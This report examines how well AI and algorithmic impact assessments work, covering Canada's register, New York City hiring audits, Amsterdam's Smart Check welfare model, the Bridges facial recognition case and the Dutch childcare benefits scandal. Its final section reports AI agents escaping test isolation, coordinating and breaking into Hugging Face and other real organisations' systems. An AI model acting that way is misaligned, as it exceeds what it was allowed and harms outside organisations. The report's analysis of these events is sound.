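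Another system, Chinook, doesn't appear by name, although the immigration department has used it to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Das and colleagues say the government may have left it out deliberately or listed it under another name. The department also may not regard it as AI.

The government calls the register an early version and is asking for comments on it. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials assembled it from existing records, including published impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests. A system that nobody had assessed or asked about could easily be missing from these records, so the register is a weak check on whether departments assess their systems.

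### Hiring audits in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required private employers to have an independent auditor test certain automated tools they use for hiring or promotion every year for differences by race and gender. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. The audit covers much less than an impact assessment. It compares selection rates between groups, and the law sets no limit on how large a difference may be.

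For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and searched 391 employers' websites about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with published audits, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

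Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. If two employers used the same ranking software on the same applicants, one might need an audit and the other might not, depending on how much weight each gave the ranking relative to other criteria.

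Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The tools may produce such similar results across groups, but employers with lower ratios had good reason to keep them private. A published ratio of 0.6 could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for not publishing. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

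In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller audited the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. A newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), says that the agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. The agency has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

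### What a missing record can mean

The researchers behind *Null Compliance* use that term for cases in which outsiders can't tell whether the law has been broken. They list seven possible reasons why a search of an employer's website might find nothing:

- the employer doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind;
- it uses one but doesn't know about the law;
- it has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
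- it is still looking or waiting for an auditor;
- it has an audit but has decided not to publish it;
- it notifies applicants by email or post;
- it has published the documents where they are hard to find.

Some of these break the law and others don't, so the 18 published audits the students found don't establish the compliance rate. The rate would be 50% if only 36 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 5% if 360 did.

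Canada's records have a similar gap. When a system is missing from the list of published assessments, the department may have skipped the assessment, decided that the directive didn't apply, or never built the system.

US federal inventories remove part of this uncertainty. Memorandum M-25-21 requires most agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year, including uses that don't need an impact assessment. Only "high-impact" uses need one, and each agency decides which of its uses qualify. An agency might list a tool that helps staff choose which benefit claims to investigate, but classify it as not high-impact because a person makes the final choice. The public would know that the tool existed, but could not infer from a missing assessment that the agency had broken the rules.

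The Dutch government's online Algorithm Register includes a field for impact assessments in each entry. For one system, which tests advisory reports automatically, this field is marked "Field not filled in". Readers can learn from the entry that the system exists, but not whether an assessment was unnecessary, unfinished or forgotten.

Regulators could reduce the ambiguity by requiring a statement from every organisation, including those with nothing to report. An employer would declare that it uses no covered tool, or explain why the law doesn't apply to the tool it uses. Some statements would still be wrong, but inspectors could check a sample of them, and regulators could penalise a false statement more easily than silence.

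### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Counts of documents show little about whether an assessment changed a project, so the rest of the evidence comes from individual cases. These are not a representative sample, because reporters and courts tend to examine systems that have gone wrong and would seldom look at one where an assessment prevented harm. A case can prove that a certain kind of failure is possible and help explain how it happened, but it can't show how common that failure is. It also rarely shows what would have happened without the assessment.

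Amsterdam's case is unusually well documented because the city gave reporters its code and ran their tests on its data. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications needed investigation, a choice caseworkers had been making. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to an official cited in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and save €2.4 million a year.

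The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. People can trace the predictions of this type of model back to the individual facts.

Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check, lists a data protection impact assessment, the Dutch human rights assessment IAMA and an AI impact assessment, among others. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check.

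The Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not. City staff presented the model to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research website, summarises its three objections:

- variables such as year of birth were discriminatory;
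- processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities was disproportionate;
- the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city responded mainly to the first objection, by dropping age and some other variables. The second was harder to fix by changing the model. The council estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so even a very accurate model would have to process the data of many honest people.

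### Testing and correcting the model

In May 2022 Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality on four measures.

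| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The fairness theorems predict this kind of conflict. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

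The city's measure has a weakness that is not obvious from its name, the false positive share. It can be equal across groups even when applicants who need no investigation face different risks of being flagged. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. If the city had equalised its measure at 15% of each group, a Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, and a non-Dutch applicant in the same position a 37% chance.

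To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. In tests, this removed most of the difference between the groups, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that needed a closer look.

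But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction widened that gap. The city hadn't checked whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

### The pilot and what followed

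In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the first test. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

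The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have reduced the number of flags by raising the score needed for one. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model fully replaced the old procedure during the pilot, so the two were not compared over the same period. The reporters also relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

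The pilot may have been too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. The city might have needed several thousand applications to be sure, and staff were uncomfortable about continuing to test on real people.

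In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The case is good evidence that an assessment process can lead an organisation to abandon a system, since the city set conditions in advance and stopped when the model didn't meet them. The project had passed all of its written assessments, so the live test seems to have mattered more. A city where officials had more to lose from cancelling might have continued despite the same results.

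Abandoning the model didn't remove the bias either. Welfare applications went back to caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. To judge the model's impact, the assessors needed to know as much about the caseworkers as about the model.

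The public register is a poor guide to Smart Check. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still describes it as more equal and more effective than staff. The entry doesn't give the results of the pilot.

### Bridges v South Wales Police

South Wales Police had also done an assessment before a court examined it. The force was piloting live facial recognition in public places. According to the court's media summary, quoted in barnoldlaw's *Biometrics and automated facial recognition* (2020), the software detects faces in a camera feed and compares them with a watchlist. It alerts an officer if a face matches and deletes the image if not.

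The police used the system about 70 times. In the presentation *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at Liberty, reports that they scanned Edward Bridges twice, once at a protest. Liberty, a civil rights organisation, represented Bridges, who lost in the High Court in 2019 and appealed.

In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), the Court of Appeal declared three failures in the police's use of facial recognition. First, the use was not "in accordance with the law", as the right to private life requires, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Second, and as a result, the police's data protection impact assessment had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures to deal with them. A team that assumes its project is lawful can complete the whole form and still miss the main risk.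 The law firm Gowling WLG, in *What do organisations thinking of using facial recognition software need to do* (2020), therefore advises organisations to assume in their assessments that the technology engages the right to privacy and is likely to infringe it.

The third failure concerned discrimination. British public authorities have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality, and the police had not properly investigated whether the software made more mistakes with some groups than others. According to Goulding's slides, the police had no access to the necessary information from the manufacturer and had not tested the software properly. The court held that the police couldn't meet their duty by pointing to a lack of evidence, though it did not find that the software was biased.

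*Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) describes the underlying issue as whether the government or the person affected should have to test an algorithm. Someone who walks past a camera can't measure its error rates, so a rule that left the testing to them would protect very few people. Under the judgment, the police broke the law by not checking for a risk, whereas in Canada's questionnaire the same omission can count in a system's favour by lowering its score.

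The court dismissed two other grounds of appeal, including the argument that the intrusion on Bridges was disproportionate to the benefits. It also did not ban the technology, so a force with clearer rules, a better assessment and proper tests could use it again. That would not satisfy people who object to any facial recognition in public. But the case does show the value of outside challenge, because nobody at the police force had rejected the assessment, and its faults were exposed only after a claimant with a lawyer and the right to sue took the force to court.

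### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The most harmful of these systems came into use before the law generally required impact assessments for them. In 2013 the Dutch government began using an algorithm to predict which parents were likely to claim childcare benefits fraudulently. According to Nature's *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do*, the risk factors included low income and dual nationality, and officials penalised families without waiting for proof. They demanded that parents repay years of allowances.

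Nature reports that 25,000 parents were affected. The Pulitzer Center report gives a figure of nearly 35,000 wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt or poverty, and more than 1,000 children went into foster care. The practice came to light in 2019, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

EU law did not require data protection assessments for high-risk uses of personal data until May 2018, five years after the algorithm came into use. IAMA dates from 2021, and the duty in Article 27 of the EU AI Act still hasn't taken effect.

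An assessment might not have prevented the scandal. Reviewers should have been able to spot the use of dual nationality as a risk factor just by reading the list of variables, and someone could have raised it even in an ordinary design meeting. But the reviewers might have been overruled, as Amsterdam's Participation Council was at first.

An assessment of the model alone would also have missed much of the harm. Amnesty International Netherlands (2023) describes the discriminatory algorithm as one contributor to the scandal. Officials chose to treat a prediction as grounds for punishment and to demand such large repayments. The same model would have ruined far fewer lives if officials had responded more mildly to its flags. An assessor therefore has to examine what officials do with flags as well as how often the flags are wrong.

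### Harm during testing

In all these cases the harm, or the risk of it, came from using a system on the public. Legal requirements for assessment mostly concern that stage. In the summer of 2026, however, several AI models caused harm while their developers were still testing them.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that hundreds had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a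 configuration error had connected them to the internet.

The affected organisations were not customers of the product being tested, so an assessment that considered only its future users would have missed them. A developer needs a separate assessment for the test itself, covering what the model could reach if the isolation failed, who would be harmed and how quickly staff could stop it.

ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations to consider reassessing a system before its operating environment changes. Connecting a test to the internet is such a change, but staff can't reassess the system if they don't know about the connection. Someone would have to check that the system is isolated before each test and monitor its isolation while the test runs.
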